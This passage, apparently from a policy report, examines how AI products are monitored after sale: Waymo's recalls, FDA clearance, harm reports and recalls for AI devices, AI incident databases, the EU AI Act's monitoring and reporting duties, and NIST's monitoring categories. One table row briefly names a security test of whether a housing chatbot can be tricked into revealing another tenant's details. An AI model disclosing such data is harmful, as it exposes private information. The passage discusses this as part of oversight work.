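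The DMV's ban followed on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

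The company stressed that the incidents in the construction zone had caused no collisions or injuries, but the 3/*n* rule shows that this is weak evidence of safety. If driverless cars had entered 30 active work zones without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury on each occasion could still be as high as about one in ten. The DMV based its decision on how often the cars went where workers were standing, without waiting for a worker to be hit.

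These reports came from schools, police, a passenger and a passing driver, most of whom weren't Waymo customers. As with the best complaints about Claude, engineers couldn't calculate an error rate from the reports but could learn which situation to test.

Once engineers know which situation causes a car to fail, they can test it with a manageable number of trials, which ordinary test driving does not allow. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, they need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure. A fleet could take a long time to meet that many by chance, but a team can stage them on a closed course and vary them in simulation. Staged closures will still be tidier than real ones, which can have missing cones and half-covered signs. Waymo is continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and the DMV will lift the ban only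 after the company shows that its corrections work.

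## Rules on monitoring AI after it is sold

California could take Waymo off its freeways because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate. Two other sets of rules require makers of AI products to check them before and after sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. The European Union's AI Act covers AI used in hiring, lending, public benefits and other sensitive areas, but its main duties for those systems don't apply yet.

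### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach American hospitals through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows the FDA that its product has "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, and doesn't have to test it on new patients first. If no comparable device is on sale, the maker can use the De Novo route and show independently that its device is safe and effective. Later products can claim equivalence to that device, as BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* explains. By April 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices.

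Two programs that look for the same tumour can fail on different patients, so equivalence to an earlier device is a weaker test for software than for a hip screw, where two screws of the same metal and shape should behave alike. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argues that gaps in evidence carry over from earlier devices to later ones, because many of the earlier devices never had rigorous clinical testing either.

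Lunde searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had evidence on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, industry led 32 of the 34 trials. The search may have missed some trials, but it would have to have missed hundreds to change the finding that few devices have been tested this way.

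A maker that expects to update its model after clearance can include a predetermined change control plan in its FDA application, setting out the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might plan to retrain its scan-reading model on images from a new scanner and release the update only if it still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of scans.

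Such a plan covers only changes the maker foresees. The length limit that made Claude's code worse in April 2026 had passed weeks of testing, so nobody would have listed it as a risk. A device built on another company's language model can also change when that company updates the model, and the FDA is still asking how device makers should detect this.

### Compulsory reports of harm

After a device goes on sale, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain kinds of harm to the FDA. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

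*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, just over one per device.

A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275) accounted for 63% of the reports on AI devices. The researchers also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of these reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type doesn't support the 98% figure, since the four largest types account for 82%. By that breakdown, reports on AI devices are about as concentrated as reports on other devices.

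These two products aren't necessarily the worst, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how much each product is used, and the same is true of the compulsory crash reports on driverless cars.

Many reports also lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger for AI devices.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
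| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

If a report doesn't give a location, an investigator can't tell whether a device is failing everywhere or only at one hospital with an unusual scanner. Manufacturers sometimes try to get missing information and fail. For example, DarioHealth noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

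The report categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the sample were of people who had used the glucose monitor, but one report described the death as unrelated to it, and the other did not indicate that it was involved. In another case, a heart analysis gave a false negative for a patient who later suffered severe chest pain. The maker reported an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, both filed as malfunctions, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert.

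### Why the form misses wrong answers

The FDA developed its reporting system for hardware such as stents and hip implants. When an implant snaps, a surgeon can see the break, and a single report is good evidence of a defect. When an AI device produces a wrong output, often nobody has a reason to report it.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease the patient doesn't have. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five patients given an 80% chance by a perfectly accurate program won't have the disease. If the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but only someone with all 100 results can see that. Even with an accurate program, 20 of the 100 would be expected not to have the disease, and no individual report could show which patients were among the other 50 without it.

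The same applies to drift, to a program that works worse for one group of patients, and to the sepsis cases that the Epic Sepsis Model missed at Michigan. Doctors may also stop looking at a program that isn't useful, and they have little reason to report it, since being unhelpful isn't normally a reportable fault.

Some AI faults do fit the form, such as a program crashing or failing to send an alert. But the form can't replace a measurement across many patients, so Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates. These would cover significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and checks on whether similar patients get similar results.

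*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of harm for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls of 5.8%, both lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. The reporting system can't establish that AI devices are safer, because they may fail less often or their failures may be harder to see.

### What recalls show

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer has decided that the product needs correcting or withdrawing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k)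 devices.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.7). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a slightly different list of 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%).

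The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware, which makes a recall much more likely. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The plausible ranges, about 2% to 17% and 1% to 13%, largely overlap.

The model also adjusted for the kinds of problem that users and manufacturers had reported, which may have removed part of the real effect. If skipping a clinical study lets a fault through, and the fault leads to reports and then a recall, comparing only devices with the same reported problems hides some of the harm done by skipping the study. Careful companies may also be more likely both to run clinical studies and to build good products. The link between missing studies and recalls is therefore plausible, but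 nobody has established its size.

Ren and colleagues' figures can also be used to test how well the reports identify recalled devices. They searched the American database and safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices with an entry in either source, 21 (27%) were recalled, before or after the entry, compared with 22 of the 826 devices with no entry (2.7%). An entry was therefore a useful warning sign, although some European notices may announce the same correction as the recall. However, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no entry.

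Recalls also depend on somebody finding the fault. In Lee and colleagues' data, companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too soon. Larger companies probably sell to more hospitals, so their faults are more likely to be found, and the study did not adjust its count of recalls per device for how much each device was used.

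Faults were not always fixed quickly after they were found. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Most AI products aren't medical devices, and their makers have no similar duty to report harm. Volunteers have tried to make up for this with public databases. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

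Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts, like totals of complaints, can rise with use or publicity even if the technology is no more dangerous. They tried to correct for this with data on driverless cars, which they could check against California's compulsory collision reports and mileage records. The incident database held 75 driverless-car incidents from 2014 to early 2025, with none in 57% of months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. They concluded that, even with corrections for mileage, delay and news coverage, a statistical model of such data couldn't determine the risk on its own.

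The researchers propose that experts use the data to place each type of incident in one of six phases, much as health agencies describe an epidemic. The phases run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. Choosing a phase requires less precise data than calculating an exact rate, but it still requires some idea of exposure. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on a code-sharing site, although one person with one copy can make thousands of fake videos.

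An expert's judgment can also be reported as if it had more evidence behind it than it does. In 2026 the incident database's blog said that deepfake fraud was now a "default business model". Four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Incident databases, like the best complaints about Claude, are more reliable as a source of cases for testers to reproduce.

### What the FDA asked in 2025 and 2026

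In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the FDA asked outsiders how they check AI medical devices in use. It pointed out that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device behaves as patients, equipment and medical practice change.

The FDA asked what people measure, where they get the data, how they divide the work between experts and software, and what decline in performance makes them act. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing device rules don't yet fully account for bias, invented content and drift.

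The FDA then published a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026. Most of the AI devices it has authorised don't generate text or images, so the paper mainly concerns future products. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's proposals for checks before sale, which borrow from how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results with real patients' data, for instance by running the device silently alongside doctors or, for riskier products, by conducting a clinical study.

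After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, watch for drift, and have clinicians review a random sample of real outputs. That review would provide an error rate, which MAUDE can't.

The paper also requests comment on whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The paper isn't a rule or even draft guidance, and comments closed on 19 October 2026.

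### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who qualifies for public benefits, as well as AI that controls safety in products such as lifts. The city's chatbot probably wouldn't count, because it only explains the housing benefit rules and doesn't decide claims.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment. The provider checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and collects the evidence in a technical file. For most stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and benefits, the provider does this itself and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, and AI inside a product such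 as a lift goes through the assessment existing law requires for lifts.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life and to include a monitoring plan in the technical file. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, including data from organisations that use the system, to check that the system still meets the requirements. For the benefits software, the plan might require caseworkers to recheck 400 randomly chosen decisions every quarter.

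Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents caused by their systems to the national authority. These are deaths, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach.

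The category of fundamental rights covers harm that the FDA's form would miss. A hiring program that rejects qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men may break equality law without physically injuring anyone. But rejected applicants see only their own result, and the pattern appears only in data on thousands of applicants. Reporting such incidents will therefore depend on how well the provider monitors its system under Article 72. Outsiders will find that monitoring hard to check, because the Act doesn't require providers to publish the results, whereas the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish theirs.

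None of these rules has taken full effect. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products. Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so they should start to matter in practice on the same dates.

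According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had wanted the duties to start once technical standards and compliance tools were available, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. A system already on sale when the duties start will generally be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

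### Obstacles to monitoring

Standards are also lacking outside Europe. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring. Rao and colleagues at NIST held three workshops in 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which the table applies to the city's chatbot.

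| Kind of monitoring | Example for a housing benefit chatbot |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are its answers still right after the income limit changes? |
| Operational | Does it respond at busy times, and do all its servers keep logs? |
| Human factors | Do tenants understand the answers and know when to ask a caseworker? |
| Security | Can someone trick it into revealing another tenant's details? |
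| Compliance | Does it follow privacy law and the city's own policies? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do more eligible tenants across the city receive the benefit? |

A company can do well at one kind of monitoring and badly at another. In 2025, some of the answers from Anthropic's servers were wrong (a functionality problem) even though the servers returned successful responses (an operational measure).

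Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards for what to measure or how to respond when a measurement looks wrong. Privacy also limits what they can look at. Even with the names removed from a log, the times and details of a user's activity may identify that person, and contracts with business customers can forbid sharing the records.

Monitoring also costs money, especially when people must review the outputs or when an AI agent works on long tasks. Companies have little incentive to pay for it, because customers may not want to buy it as an extra and publishing an incident exposes a company to lawsuits and bad publicity. Researchers who want to study a system in use can wait months for approval.

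Asking users to help with monitoring shifts the burden onto them. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when unhappy, which would give the surveys the same bias as complaints.

NIST's report offers no method for overcoming these obstacles. It also doesn't measure how common they are, because its evidence is what participants said and researchers wrote. The workshops focused on problems, so organisations that monitor their systems successfully may have had less to contribute.

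### Whether monitoring can justify lighter checks

The best argument for accepting more uncertainty before sale is that practical tests will miss some faults. A device that answers open questions can receive more possible inputs than a trial can include. By the 3/*n* rule, a trial of 1,000 patients without a failure is still compatible with a failure rate of three in 1,000, and a widely used product might serve 1,000 patients in a day.

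A trial also tests only one version of a tool, and if it takes two years, the maker may have replaced the underlying model several times before the results arrive. Meanwhile, patients who can't easily see a specialist go without a tool that might be better than the care they have. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the consultancy asked for this trade before the FDA raised it. Innolitics advises device makers and so has an interest in the outcome.

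But the argument depends on monitoring to find the faults, and the existing system often misses them. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's proposal would make manufacturers responsible for the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told the publication that the agency may rely heavily on companies for updates. Companies would then be collecting the evidence that could force their own products off the market.

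Some errors are also much easier to find before sale. Suppose a scan reader misses 10% of tumours instead of the 5% its maker claims. A test on 300 old scans with known tumours would take weeks and would rarely fail to reveal the problem, because it would produce about 30 misses instead of 15. After sale, nobody knows that the program has missed a tumour until the patient returns with symptoms, perhaps a year or more later, when it is too late for early treatment.

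Under the 510(k) system, a weak device can do further damage because other makers can seek clearance for their own devices by claiming equivalence to it. Monitoring might expose the first device's faults only after several of these later devices have reached hospitals.

The FDA may also need new legislation to enforce the proposed controls after sale, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

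Much of the disagreement depends on which faults are in question. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for a trial large enough to find a fault that affects one patient in 50,000, but a poor one for the few hundred test cases that would reveal a common fault. The FDA's paper keeps benchmarks and some confirmation with patients' data, so the dispute is over how much testing to require for each level of risk. A program that drafts a summary for a doctor can start with less evidence than one that tells a patient at home not to go to hospital.

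To make the trade enforceable, Lee and colleagues suggest issuing clearances that expire unless the maker provides confirming data. For example, the FDA might clear a device that had a 5% error rate in a test of 300 cases, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. The maker would then have a year to get clinicians to check 3,000 randomly chosen real cases, which would cut the margin to about 0.8 points. At ten minutes a case, that is 500 hours of work, which most companies with a widely used product could afford.

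Under the present rules, a cleared device stays on sale until someone finds a fault serious enough for a recall. If clearances had an expiry date, a maker that failed to collect the post-sale data would lose its clearance.
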